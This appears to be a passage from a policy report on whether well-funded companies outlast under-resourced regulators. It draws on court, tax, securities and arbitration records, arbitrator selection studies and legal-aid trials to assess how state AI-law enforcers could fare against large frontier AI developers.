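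Very large companies hardly appear in the older data. Wheeler and colleagues say that Fortune 500 companies were very rare among their cases, and that most state agencies and attorneys general's offices were small until recently. When they singled out railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers as likely to be very large, these companies were only 1.4 points ahead of governments. The federal study has the same gap in its data, since only 7% of its cases between businesses and state or local governments were between a big company and a local government.

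The state data suggest that a government's size matters. City and state governments beat business organizations by 6.9 points, but small-town governments lost to them by 10 points. A spending model would predict such a loss for a regulator much smaller than its opponent. But the small-town result comes from 94 cases and the city and state result from 162, so either gap could easily be due to chance.

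Cases that reach appeal are also a selected group. As Priest and Klein argued, parties tend to settle clear cases and fight over close ones, which hides some of the advantage a strong party has. Wheeler and colleagues also left out appeals that the parties dropped or settled. They counted whoever won the immediate appeal as the winner, so a company counts as a loser if it lost but delayed a penalty for two years, or if it lost on the facts but persuaded the court to read the law narrowly.

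### Why governments win

Kritzer (2003), in *The Government Gorilla*, argued that governments win because they write the rules, an explanation that has little to do with money. Legislatures decide who carries the burden of proof and how closely courts review official decisions. Governments also set up the courts and often choose the judges, who may feel some loyalty to the system that appointed them.

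In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016) tested this explanation against others. They interviewed more than 60 federal appeal judges and analyzed 4,736 votes by judges from 1997 to 2002. Several judges agreed with Kritzer, and one said that Congress had written the burdens of proof and standards of review to favor the national government.

Many of the judges attributed the government's success to better lawyers. Federal lawyers who argued appeals had a median of 19 earlier cases in these courts, compared with 5 for lawyers representing large corporations. One judge thought that a comparison limited to major corporations would give a different result, while another said that even lawyers from the big firms struggled against career Justice Department lawyers.

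The quality of its lawyers explains only a small part of the US government's success on appeal. Szmer and colleagues scored each side's legal team by its experience, size and law schools. In a typical case, a judge was 37 percentage points more likely to vote for the appellant when the appellant was the government, and 36 points more likely once the researchers allowed for the quality of the lawyers. The government had a much smaller advantage as the defending party, when the appellant's chance of winning a judge's vote was 8 points lower. The difference suggests that a good deal of the government's success comes from choosing which defeats to appeal.

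Resources mattered less in cases that didn't involve the federal government, including those involving states. Stronger parties still did better when defending an appeal, but not when bringing one. A judge was still about 8 percentage points more likely to vote for an appellant with a clearly better legal team than for one with a clearly worse team.

A small AI regulator would not have all of these advantages. The legislature writes the rules and may not favor the regulator. California's lawmakers, for example, weakened SB 53 before they passed it. All three state laws leave the burden of proof with the attorney general. The European Commission is better placed because it decides cases itself.

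Choosing which cases to appeal also requires many defeats to choose from. The Solicitor General can pick the best tenth of the government's, but an enforcement team with room for a few lawsuits at once may have only one or two in its first years, although it can still be selective about which companies it sues. Judicial loyalty may not help a state much either, since a developer that wants to overturn a state law can usually sue in federal court.

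Credibility is also an advantage for government lawyers, and a less expensive one. Some judges told Szmer and colleagues that they trust these lawyers because they admit the weak points in their arguments and can speak for the public interest in a way that private parties usually can't. An attorney general's office earns this trust over many years and kinds of case, so a new AI team within it could benefit from the start. The team could also lose that trust quickly by overstating what a model can do.

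### After *Loper Bright*

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a rule that had favored the federal government. Since the Court's *Chevron* decision in 1984, federal courts had generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges preferred another. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reading persuasive, but they no longer have to adopt it. One judge whom Szmer and colleagues interviewed had named *Chevron* as a reason courts side with the government.

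Historical figures suggest that the federal government can have an advantage over businesses in court without *Chevron*, which was decided in 1984. Songer and colleagues found that its net advantage was 27.6 points in 1925–1936, 9.3 points in 1946–1960 and 32.3 points in 1970–1988, a period mostly before *Chevron*. The comparison is rough because courts also deferred to agencies in other ways before 1984. The studies described above all use decisions made before 2024, so the size of any change since then is unknown.

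*Loper Bright* has little direct effect on the AI laws now in force. It applies to federal courts reviewing federal agencies, and state and EU courts follow their own standards. In a penalty case under the state AI laws, the court makes the decision itself, so it has no agency ruling to defer to.

The ruling would matter much more if Congress created a federal AI regulator. The statute would probably contain vague terms, because legislators find it hard to define technical concepts that change every year. Under *Chevron*, the regulator could have settled the meaning of a term such as "catastrophic risk" by adopting a reasonable definition. Now a developer can offer its own definition and the judge will choose the better one, so the richer side's lawyers could make a real difference.

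Congress could avoid much of this problem through careful drafting. *Loper Bright* allows a statute to give an agency the power to define a term, within limits that Congress sets. The decision also left in place the deference that courts give to an agency's findings of fact, which matters for AI because many disputes will depend on whether a developer's safety tests were adequate.

### How the securities regulator treats big firms

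Most enforcement actions end in a settlement or an agency order, so court statistics leave out most of what regulators do. Gadinis (2012), in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, examined actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against investment banks and brokerage firms up to April 2007 and found that big firms fared better than small ones in several ways.

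Gadinis found that the SEC targeted only the company, and no employee or manager, in 40% of its actions against big firms and 10% of its actions against smaller ones. In cases with the same violation and similar harm to investors, big firms and their employees more often faced an administrative proceeding instead of a court case. This matters because a court injunction is more likely to lead to a ban from the securities industry. Even within administrative proceedings, the SEC was less likely to ban big firms or their staff.

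Bigger legal budgets could explain this, but it may also be harder to hold one person responsible in a large organization. Gadinis also raises the concern that SEC officials who hope for a job in the industry may treat large firms leniently. Outsiders can't easily check this because the SEC's announcements do not name the officials who negotiate administrative settlements. He recommends that the agency disclose their names. AI regulators might face the same suspicion, since they recruit from the same pool of people as the developers.

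*Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* studies the effect of tougher enforcement using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of corporate accounting scandals. It reports signs that the SEC acted more strongly against large firms after the law passed. If so, new legislation can change how a regulator treats large firms.

The securities figures are only a loose guide to AI disputes, since the state AI laws penalize companies and do not threaten employees with a ban. Still, they help explain why a regulator's win rate can mislead, because an SEC settlement that bans an executive and one that only fines his employer would both count as wins.

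### How much of a tax claim survives

The numbers are better for tax enforcement, because an examiner puts a dollar figure on each claim and official auditors have compared it with the final bill. When an examiner at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposes extra tax or a penalty, the company can take the dispute to the IRS Office of Appeals, a part of the same agency that tries to settle cases without going to court. Unlike the examiners, this office may reduce a claim to reflect the "hazards of litigation", meaning the risk that the IRS would lose. Its settlements therefore give some idea of how much less a legal claim is worth once an official accounts for that risk.

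The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1995 that the IRS assessed only 27% of the extra tax that its examiners had recommended for large corporations between 1988 and 1994. The share assessed ranged from less than 1% to 103% across IRS districts, and IRS officials warned that refund claims and business losses can lower it regardless of audit quality. An earlier GAO report cited an IRS estimate that the very largest corporations appealed 80% to 90% of recommended taxes. The IRS's appeals office settled almost 90% of those amounts, and the rest went to court.

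Smaller taxpayers were less successful than large corporations at reducing IRS claims, but they also paid less of what remained. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1998) reports that, for audits closed in fiscal year 1992, the IRS assessed 76% of the tax it had recommended after its simplest audits and 20% after audits of the largest corporations. It then collected 56% of the assessed tax after the simple audits and 97% from the corporations. Overall, the IRS therefore collected about 43% of the tax it had recommended after the simple audits and 19% from the corporations. Since large companies contest the bill but pay once it is settled, a regulator facing one should worry less about collecting a penalty than about establishing it.

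More recent figures look worse. In *Barriers Exist to Properly Evaluating Transfer Pricing Issues* (2016), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined disputes over transfer pricing. Transfer prices are what branches of one multinational charge each other, and they help determine which country taxes the profits. In appealed cases from 2012 to 2014, examiners had proposed about $10.5 billion in adjustments. IRS Appeals cut $8.5 billion, and after later steps the IRS assessed only about $321 million, or 3% of the proposed amount. Transfer pricing is a fairly good analogy for AI compliance because both depend on expert judgments about facts inside the company.

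Penalties shrank even more. In *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019), TIGTA followed 195 appeals by large businesses over penalties for underpaying tax. Examiners had proposed $772.9 million in penalties, and Appeals rejected 98.9% of that amount. A company can avoid this kind of penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, a defense much like the one that the state AI laws give developers for false statements about risk. In 92 of the 153 cases where the whole penalty was dropped, however, it was dropped because the IRS ended up assessing no extra tax.

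Businesses with more than $10 million in assets were also penalized less often in the first place. Among audits that led to at least $10,000 in extra tax, TIGTA found penalties in 6% of large-business cases and 25% of small-business cases. IRS managers said that most large companies have their own tax departments, and that a large company's error is less likely to be big enough to trigger a penalty. A few IRS employees also said that examiners became reluctant to propose penalties because Appeals so often rejected them. Past settlements can therefore affect what a regulator asks for in later cases.

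Some of the IRS's original claims may have been too high or wrong, so these results don't prove that the companies won by outspending the agency. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1997) gave several reasons why so little of the claims survived, including vague tax law that both sides could reasonably read differently, and audits that made it hard for examiners to gather enough support for their claims. A 1991 GAO testimony also cited training that had fallen behind changes in the economy and the law. An AI regulator is likely to have the same problems.

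Even the IRS's own overseers can't always tell why it conceded a claim. TIGTA reviewed 39 international cases from 2015 in which IRS Appeals had abandoned claims worth $348 million. In 27 of them, the files did not adequately explain the decision. TIGTA found the other 12 satisfactory, and they accounted for $272 million, most of the money. Outsiders see even less, because tax settlements are confidential.

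The IRS has powers that an AI regulator might lack. It receives a tax return from every corporation each year, and its audits of large corporations take four years on average, according to GAO's *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013). It still has trouble choosing the right returns to audit. TIGTA reviewed 10,755 large-business returns that one IRS selection system had picked for audit and found that 47% of the audits ended with no change. Many of those companies may have paid the right amount, or the examiners may have missed errors.

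A shortage of staff or skill can also keep an agency from opening a case. In tax year 2011 the IRS examined 2.7% of the returns filed by partnerships with more than $10 million in assets. By 2023 the figure was below 0.1%, according to a TIGTA report described in CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026), while the number of such partnerships had more than doubled in 15 years. The IRS's win rate against these partnerships would not reflect the returns it never examined.

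## What the records of arbitration show

A regulator with only a few lawyers might prefer arbitration to court because it has a reputation for being quicker and cheaper. Arbitration is mostly unavailable for penalties under the AI laws, but governments have long taken trade and investment disputes to panels of temporary adjudicators. The records of those disputes cover hundreds of cases between parties with very unequal resources.

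### Whether a regulator can arbitrate

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement. Two companies can let an arbitrator decide which of them owes the other money, because the money is theirs to bargain over. A regulator enforces duties that a company owes to the public, and its officials usually can't hand that job to someone the legislature didn't choose. A fine is also a punishment, which most legal systems reserve for courts and public authorities. Article 2060 of the French Civil Code bars arbitration of disputes that involve public bodies or public policy, though other statutes make exceptions.

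Courts more readily allow arbitration of private claims based on regulatory law. In *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985), the US Supreme Court let companies arbitrate antitrust claims against each other. A private arbitration clause does not bind the regulator, however. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Court held that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could sue an employer even though the worker had agreed to arbitrate. An AI developer's terms of service may therefore keep customers out of court, but they can't stop an attorney general from suing.

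US federal agencies can agree to binding arbitration under the Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996. Both sides must consent, and their agreement must set a maximum award. The act directs agencies to consider avoiding arbitration when a case needs an authoritative ruling, raises significant policy questions, seriously affects outsiders or requires a full public record. An early dispute over the meaning of an AI law would probably meet most of these conditions. The act also bars the use of an award as precedent.

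Agencies have seldom used this power in major enforcement cases, but the Justice Department did so in an antitrust case with some resemblance to a technical AI dispute. In September 2019 it sued to stop the aluminum company Novelis from buying its rival Aleris for $2.6 billion. The main dispute was whether aluminum sheet for car bodies was its own market or competed with steel. The two sides let an arbitrator decide that question, and agreed in advance that Novelis would sell Aleris's North American car-sheet business if the department won and that the department would drop the case if it lost. The arbitrator, a private antitrust lawyer, ruled for the department in March 2020, about six months after it sued.

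An AI regulator might use the same method to settle whether retraining had changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. But the 1996 act does not cover state attorneys general, so their power to do this depends on their own state's law.

Tax authorities also arbitrate, but only against each other. When two countries both want to tax the same profits of a multinational, their officials negotiate under a tax treaty. Some treaties send the dispute to arbitrators if the talks fail, often after two years, and many of these require the panel to adopt one side's figure, a method called final-offer arbitration. The company usually starts the process but is not a party to it, and the panel divides the right to tax but does not decide penalties. Each government expects to be on both sides of such disputes, which makes an occasional loss easier to accept. An AI regulator would always be the accuser,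 so it has less reason to accept arbitration.

Even governments disagree over the choice of forum. *Africa Wants Precedence For UN Tax Pact's Dispute Protocol* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the 54-member African Group wants the dispute protocol of a new UN tax convention to override similar mechanisms already in force, unless the parties agree otherwise.

### Arbitration under EU merger commitments

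The European Commission uses arbitration without giving up its own powers. It can approve a merger on condition that the merged company makes commitments, such as giving rivals access to a network or to software interfaces. Checking that access daily would take more staff than the Commission has, so some commitments let the rivals enforce it themselves. For example, the 2020 commitments for Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit included a fast-track dispute procedure that third parties could use.

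Under a typical clause, a rival that believes the merged company has refused it access first complains to the company. An independent trustee, whom the company pays and the Commission approves, then proposes a solution. If that fails, the rival can go to arbitration on a short timetable. The rival only has to present prima facie evidence, meaning enough to support its claim if nobody contradicts it. It then wins unless the company proves otherwise. The Commission may send the arbitrators its opinion and explain how to interpret the commitments, and it can still fine the company or reopen the merger decision.

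Shifting the burden of proof addresses the rival's lack of facts, since the company holds the records that would show whether it complied. In the contest model, a lighter burden of proof had the same effect as a much larger budget. The trustee also gives the rival access to technical help it does not have to pay for.

Few arbitrations under these clauses have become public, so the clauses' effect is hard to measure. They may work mostly as a threat, or rivals may avoid using them for fear of antagonizing a company they depend on. Such clauses would also suit only some of an AI developer's duties. Outside researchers who had been promised access to a model would know if the developer refused them, but nobody outside the company would notice a broken promise about in-house testing.

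### What trade disputes show about unequal parties

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints that one country has broken its trade agreements with another. The complaining country must first hold private talks, called consultations, and can then ask for a panel, usually of three people chosen for that case. Panels resemble arbitration more than a court, though they are not strictly arbitration because members accept the procedure when they join. *Developing Countries in the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (Nottage, 2009) describes the system, created in 1995, as a shift from economic power toward the rule of law, which many expected to benefit smaller countries.

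Developing countries won full concessions more often under the WTO than under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), but rich countries' success rate rose much more. Busch and Reinhardt (2003), in *Developing Countries and GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, compared complaints under the two systems. Under GATT, rich complainants won full concessions in 40% of their disputes and developing countries in 36%. Under the WTO, the figures rose to 74% and 50%, so the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 24.

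Busch and Reinhardt traced the gap largely to early settlement. Defendants make their most generous concessions before a panel rules, and developing countries were less able to obtain them. A later article, *Legal Capacity and Developing Country Performance in the Panel Stage*, describes similar findings in earlier research. This pattern fits the bargaining models, in which a poor plaintiff gains little by threatening to go to trial, so a fairer forum alone would not help a regulator that can't afford to prepare a case.

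Poor countries might also hold back from filing complaints for fear of losing aid or trade. Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, tested this by looking at which countries poor countries filed complaints against. A country that fears retaliation would pick weak defendants, while one that is short of lawyers would save them for the most valuable cases, which are usually against large economies. They found evidence that a shortage of lawyers affected the choice of defendant, and none that fear of retaliation did. An AI enforcement team that can handle only two to four lawsuits might likewise concentrate on the largest developers and leave smaller ones alone, even if the smaller ones comply less.

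*Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (Busch, 2007) describes a survey of WTO members in which 88% of the delegations that answered attributed the largest members' advantage to legal capacity, which covers the number and experience of officials, money for litigation and support from business. Only 48% named market power. These are opinions, and a delegation may find it easier to admit that it lacks lawyers, which donors can fix, than that it fears a trading partner.

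Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) used the same survey to build a better measure of capacity, an index that combined answers about professional staff, the organization of trade work at home and at the WTO's base in Geneva, and experience with cases. None of the commonly used proxies correlated strongly with the index. The number of posts in an AI enforcement team may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can run a case.

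A country's legal capacity also seems to deter investigations of its firms. *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (2008), by the same researchers, used the index to study 1,321 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2005. In these investigations, a government examines whether foreign firms are selling goods at unfairly low prices, and it may impose duties on them. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge these measures at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to be investigated. The outcomes of filed cases don't show this deterrent effect. Similarly, a regulator known to be capable might have few disputes because developers are more careful with it.

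*Litigation for Sale* finds that firms contribute fact-finding, research and litigation work to their governments' WTO cases, which eases the governments' shortage of resources and signals how strong a case is. An AI regulator could get similar help from a developer's customers or competitors. But these helpers influence which cases go forward, and no one may sponsor cases about violations that harm the public but no particular company.

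The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has not functioned since 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing it. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves instead. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that 61 members had joined this arrangement and that it had resolved two appeals. Arbitration can thus replace a missing court, but only between parties that have accepted it in advance, and a country that benefits from the court's absence has no reason to join. A developer that expects a slow court case to favor it would have equally little reason to agree to fast arbitration.

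### The advisory centre for trade disputes

In 2001 a group of WTO members set up the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva to give developing countries the legal capacity they lacked. The centre's lawyers give its members free opinions on WTO law and represent them in disputes at reduced rates. If two members end up on opposite sides, the centre represents one and pays outside counsel to represent the other on similar terms.

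Rich members each contributed at least $1 million under the founding agreement. Developing members paid a one-time sum of $50,000 to $300,000, depending on their income and share of world trade, and the least developed countries paid nothing. Part of the money went into an endowment, which protects the centre from yearly budget decisions. A legislature could give an AI enforcement unit similar protection, which California's consumer-protection fund lacked when the state drew it down for other purposes.

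*Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (Bown and McCulloch, 2010) found that the centre had done little to bring new countries into the WTO dispute system. It mainly helped countries that had already litigated to do more, including bringing cases alone and over smaller amounts of trade. Cheap lawyers therefore help a government that already knows it has a case more than one that has no officials to notice a violation, and noticing may be the harder part of an AI dispute. The centre's help is also mostly legal, while much of the cost of an AI case would be for technical evidence.

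### The investor-state record

Investment treaties let foreign companies take a government to binding arbitration over a law or decision that harms their investment, a right they rarely have elsewhere. The company is always the claimant, so these cases resemble a developer's lawsuit against an AI law more than a penalty case. *Statute of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution (finalization)* (2026), a presentation by the secretariat of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), reports that more than 130 economies have faced such cases, about 80 of them developing countries.

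Governments do reasonably well overall in investment treaty arbitration. Franck and Wylie's *Predicting Outcomes in Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2015) found that states won more cases than investors. Investors who won received an average award of $45.6 million and recovered, on average, about 35% of what they had claimed.

The evidence on whether rich states do better than poor ones is mixed. Earlier work by Franck found no reliable link between a country's level of development and the outcome, but Behn, Berge and Langford (2018), in *Poor States or Poor Governance?*, found that richer states fared better as defendants. They suggest that the quality of particular institutions may explain this, since states with better protection of property rights and more impartial bureaucracies had better results, but states that were more democratic overall did not. *International Arbitration of Investment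 Disputes* similarly finds that higher income and a stronger rule of law each make an investor's victory less likely.

An impartial bureaucracy could help a state in arbitration by treating investors better, so that their claims are weaker, or by keeping records that make its decisions easier to defend. The win rates don't distinguish between these effects. An AI regulator can do both by treating developers consistently and giving a written reason for each decision. These practices cost much less than a large legal team and are useful in any forum.

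Company size seems to affect who wins. Van Harten and Malysheuski (2016), in *Who Has Benefited Financially from Investment Treaty Arbitration?*, found that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue won 71% of the 48 cases they took to a decision on the merits, compared with 42% of 166 cases for other claimants. Part of the gap may arise because large companies can afford advice that screens out weak claims before filing. The leading frontier AI developers also have annual revenue above $10 billion.

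Defending a case is expensive even for a state that wins. A 2021 study by Hodgson, Kryvoi and Hrcka put the average cost at about $4.7 million for the state and $6.4 million for the investor, with the arbitrators' costs at around $1 million. An average defense would use up more than two years of California's $2.2 million annual budget for enforcing SB 53. But the gap between the two sides is fairly modest by the standards of AI disputes, which suggests that states find the money when a case threatens an important policy. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost its claim against Uruguay, but only after about six years. Critics worry that governments delay regulation when they face the prospect of such a case, so a company may gain time even from a claim it loses.

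### The planned advisory centre for investment disputes

UNCITRAL's members have negotiated an advisory centre for investment disputes that is based largely on the trade model. UNCITRAL's *Statute of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution*, which the commission adopted in principle in 2024, tasks the centre with providing training and dispute support to governments, particularly those of developing countries. UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) sets out the proposed finances, which the table compares with those of the trade centre.

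| | Advisory Centre on WTO Law | Investment advisory centre |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Open since 2001 | Statute finalized in July 2026; not yet open |
| Funding | Endowment and contributions, mostly from rich members | Yearly contributions toward a notional budget of $4.5 million |
| Contribution per member | At least $1 million for rich members; $50,000 to $300,000 for developing ones; nothing for the least developed | Capped at 1% of the budget for the least developed countries, rising to 10% for the largest contributors |
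| Fees for work on a case | $25 an hour for the least developed countries, up to $200 for richer developing members, in the founding agreement | Five rates, rising with the country's contribution group |
| Who comes first | Developing members and the least developed countries | The least developed countries |

The centre's yearly budget would be slightly less than what a state spends on an average defense. It could therefore afford advice, training and help with selected stages of cases, but probably not many full defenses unless fees covered a large part of the work.

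The draft also guards against a centre with many clients and few donors. At least 20 members must join before the statute takes effect, including five of the least developed countries, and the members' maximum contributions must add up to the full budget. If only 20 joined, with the five least developed countries capped at 1% each, the other 15 would need caps averaging more than 6%. Some of those 15 would have to be fairly rich countries, which have less use for the service. At the Paris meeting in December 2025, delegates argued that contributions should not count as payment for services and that richer members should join to build the capacity of others.

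Member governments settled most of these points at the commission's session in June and July 2026 but could not agree on a headquarters. According to the ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from a Russian legal research center, Bangkok and Rabat were still competing, and the commission left the location out rather than delay the text. The commission expects to recommend a site in 2027. According to Interfax's *РФ не видит пользы в идее ЕС создать новый международный инвестиционный суд*, Russia's economy minister said that the UN General Assembly adopted the statute in November 2026. Countries still have to ratify it.

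The same session adopted 11 supplementary rules for investment cases, covering matters such as evidence, costs and outside funding of claims. The ICLRC observers judged that most of them strengthen states' position. Governments have spent years negotiating rules and a shared source of lawyers, and the lawyers are not yet available. AI regulators that wanted to pool their expertise would face the same questions about who pays, who gets help first and where the office should be, although a few US states with nearly identical laws should find it easier to agree.

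### Who chooses the arbitrators

Parties to an arbitration usually help choose who decides their case, which litigants in court normally can't do. In a typical investment case, each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides, the two arbitrators or an outside body choose the third. Van den Berg (2011) examined about 150 investment rulings and found 34 dissenting opinions, nearly all of them in favor of the party that had appointed the dissenter. This may simply be because lawyers appoint people who already share their view. Whatever the reason, the third arbitrator often has the deciding vote, and a party that knows the field well can make a better choice.

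Many American companies require employees and customers to arbitrate, and studies of these cases have found that companies that arbitrate often tend to do better. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 1,213 awards and found that employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared only once and 16.9% against those that appeared repeatedly. Their win rate was lower still when the same arbitrator had handled an earlier case involving the employer. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) studied 4,839 consumer cases and likewise found that the companies that arbitrated most often did better. Selection may explain some of this difference, since a large employer with a good complaints procedure can settle the strongest claims before they reach an arbitrator. Some plaintiffs' lawyers had also become repeat players, filing many claims against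 the same company.

Egan, Matvos and Seru's *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* isolates the effect of choosing the arbitrator. In disputes between investors and stockbrokers, both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, strike out some and rank the rest. Arbitrators whose past awards tended to favor the industry were 40% more likely to be selected than those whose awards tended to favor consumers.

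An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a list has ten arbitrators, five who lean toward companies and five who lean toward claimants, and each side may strike four. The company knows how each arbitrator leans and strikes four of the five who lean toward claimants. The claimant doesn't know and strikes four at random. If the provider then picks at random from the remaining names, the chance that the arbitrator leans toward the company is five in six. If both sides know how the arbitrators lean, one of each kind remains and the odds are even.

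Egan, Matvos and Seru also found that competition among arbitrators makes the problem worse. Arbitrators who want work have a reason to please the side that checks their past decisions, so the whole pool becomes more favorable to industry. The researchers suggest giving the parties less say in choosing arbitrators.

A regulator could vet arbitrators more easily than a consumer could. An attorney general's office can research ten candidates in a day or two, which is one of the least expensive ways to reduce a developer's advantage. The shortage of suitable arbitrators is a bigger problem. Few lawyers understand how developers test frontier models, and many of those who do have probably worked for a developer or hope to. Research also can't remove the incentive to favor a company when an arbitrator expects several future cases involving that company and perhaps only one with a given state.

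Ethics rules reduce this problem but do not solve it. Aceris Law's *UNCITRAL Code Of Conduct For Arbitrators* (2026) describes a voluntary 2023 code for investment cases. Under the code, arbitrators should disclose conflicts and should not act as lawyers or experts in related cases while serving. For three years afterward, they should not take on those roles in disputes involving the same measures or the same parties. The parties can waive these restrictions.

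A more thorough answer is a permanent bench. UNCITRAL's members are negotiating a standing tribunal for investment disputes, whose judges would be appointed in advance and assigned to cases without either side choosing them. Its supporters argue that permanent judges would have less reason to please parties who might otherwise appoint them again. Mondaq's *Investment Arbitration* objects that governments, normally the defendants, would control the appointments while investors would have no equivalent role. In an AI case the government would be the accuser, and the developer could object that the legislature that chose the panel had also written the law the developer was accused of breaking. Legal systems address the same objection to ordinary courts by giving judges long terms and protection from dismissal.

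### Arguments for and against arbitrating AI disputes

Arbitration providers have begun to market their services for AI disputes. JAMS, a large American provider, published rules for them in 2024. Advocates of technology arbitration mainly argue that arbitrators can decide faster than crowded courts, that the parties can pick someone who understands the technology, and that confidential proceedings protect trade secrets and model weights. Providers earn fees from each case, so their claims about speed and cost deserve some caution. They also mostly have in mind contract disputes between companies.

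A regulator's strongest reason to choose arbitration is that the arbitrator can be a technical expert. A judge with no technical training has to rely on the two sides' experts, and a rich developer can hire more of them. An arbitrator who can read a test log herself would reduce this advantage. But a regulator can get much of this benefit in court if the judge appoints a neutral expert.

It is less certain that arbitration will be quick. The Novelis arbitration took about six months because it dealt with one question and both sides wanted an answer before the merger deadline, but investment cases take years. The parties also pay the arbitrators' fees, whereas taxpayers pay for judges, so a long arbitration is harder on a small enforcement budget.

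Confidentiality would help regulators get some evidence, because a developer may hand over more if it trusts that rivals won't see it. The JAMS rules limit inspection of an AI system to experts who work in a secure environment that the system's owner sets up. That protects weights and training data, but excludes the regulator's own engineers and lets the developer control the conditions of the inspection. Courts can also protect trade secrets by sealing documents or restricting who may read them.

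A secret award does more harm than a sealed exhibit. Other states with nearly identical laws would not learn how an arbitrator interpreted the word "extensively", and the public would not learn whether a model had been unsafe. The developer would be a party to every such arbitration, so it alone would know the whole record. It would keep the advantage of what Galanter calls a repeat player and deny that advantage to the regulators. Open-records laws may prevent a public agency from promising full secrecy, and a statute could require the agency to publish the award.

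An arbitration award, even if published, would not bind anyone in later cases, whereas a court of appeal can settle what the law means. Arbitration is therefore better suited to disputes about facts, which are unlikely to recur in the same form, than to disputes about what a new statute means.

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, an American court can set aside an arbitration award for fraud, evident bias, serious misconduct or a decision beyond the arbitrator's powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of law. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the parties cannot widen these grounds by contract. These limits help a poorer regulator because a developer that loses can't delay compliance by spending two years on appeals. But the regulator also has no remedy if it loses because the arbitrator misread the statute. It could limit that risk by sending only factual questions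 to an arbitrator, as the Justice Department did with Novelis, and leaving a court to interpret the statute.

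## What experiments show

Randomized trials can separate the effect of a party's resources from the strength of its case. Court and arbitration records can't fully do this, because a party with money can also afford to choose its disputes. If researchers assign lawyers by lot, the groups with and without one should have equally good cases on average, so a clear difference in results comes from the lawyer. Most of these trials involved poor tenants or benefit claimants, and most laboratory studies of settlement used students bargaining over small sums. Neither group has much in common with a state suing an AI developer, but the trials help show when extra legal help is worth having.

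### Trials of free lawyers

Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, studied 268 tenants whose landlords had sued them for unpaid rent in Manhattan in 1993 and 1994. By one estimate from that time, 98% of landlords in New York's housing court had a lawyer and 12% of tenants did. The researchers randomly assigned half of the tenants to a free legal service. The court ruled against 32% of the tenants in that group and 52% of the others. Only 56% of the first group received a lawyer. After adjusting for this, Seron and colleagues estimated that the court ruled against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without.

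Most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms with little or no experience of housing law. Each handled one or two cases, with close help from legal aid staff. They worked out how much rent the tenant actually owed, negotiated time to pay, and pursued welfare agencies that had paid too little or paid the wrong landlord. The cases took longer, averaging 111 days against 82 in the other group, but the parties filed further motions after judgment in 13% of them, compared with 29% in the other group.

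New York later offered free lawyers to poor tenants on a much larger scale. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses court data from 2016 to 2019 and finds that tenants who got lawyers lost possession less often and owed less money. This evidence is weaker because the city did not assign lawyers randomly, but it suggests that the benefit was not limited to one small project.

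Other trials found no benefit. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, followed 207 people in the Boston area with disputes over unemployment benefits. A well-regarded student legal service at Harvard offered to represent 78 of them, chosen at random. Judges ruled for 76% of those who got the offer and 72% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer delayed the decision by about two weeks, which matters to someone with no income.

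The same researchers then ran two eviction trials in Massachusetts with Hennessy. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes a trial in which one group of tenants was offered full representation and the other could use a "lawyer for the day", who helped only with negotiations at the courthouse. The extra hours of legal help made no visible difference. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) describes the trial in a different court, where the lawyers made a large difference.

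| Trial | Offered a lawyer | Comparison group | Result, offered a lawyer against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan housing court | 134 tenants | 134 tenants with no offer | Court ruled against 32% and 52% |
| Boston unemployment appeals | 78 claimants | 129 claimants with no offer | 76% and 72% won |
| Massachusetts housing court | 85 tenants, about 12.4 hours of lawyers' time each | 99 tenants, about 1.7 hours each | 33% and 34% kept their homes |
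| Massachusetts district court | 76 tenants | 53 tenants, who had help only with forms | 66% and 38% kept their homes |

### Why lawyers mattered in some courts

In the Massachusetts housing court, the two sides almost always met with a housing specialist before their case reached the judge. The specialist was a court employee who could look into the facts, suggest terms and predict how the judge would rule. If the two sides still disagreed, the judge pressed them to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence, so lawyers had few chances to use extra preparation.

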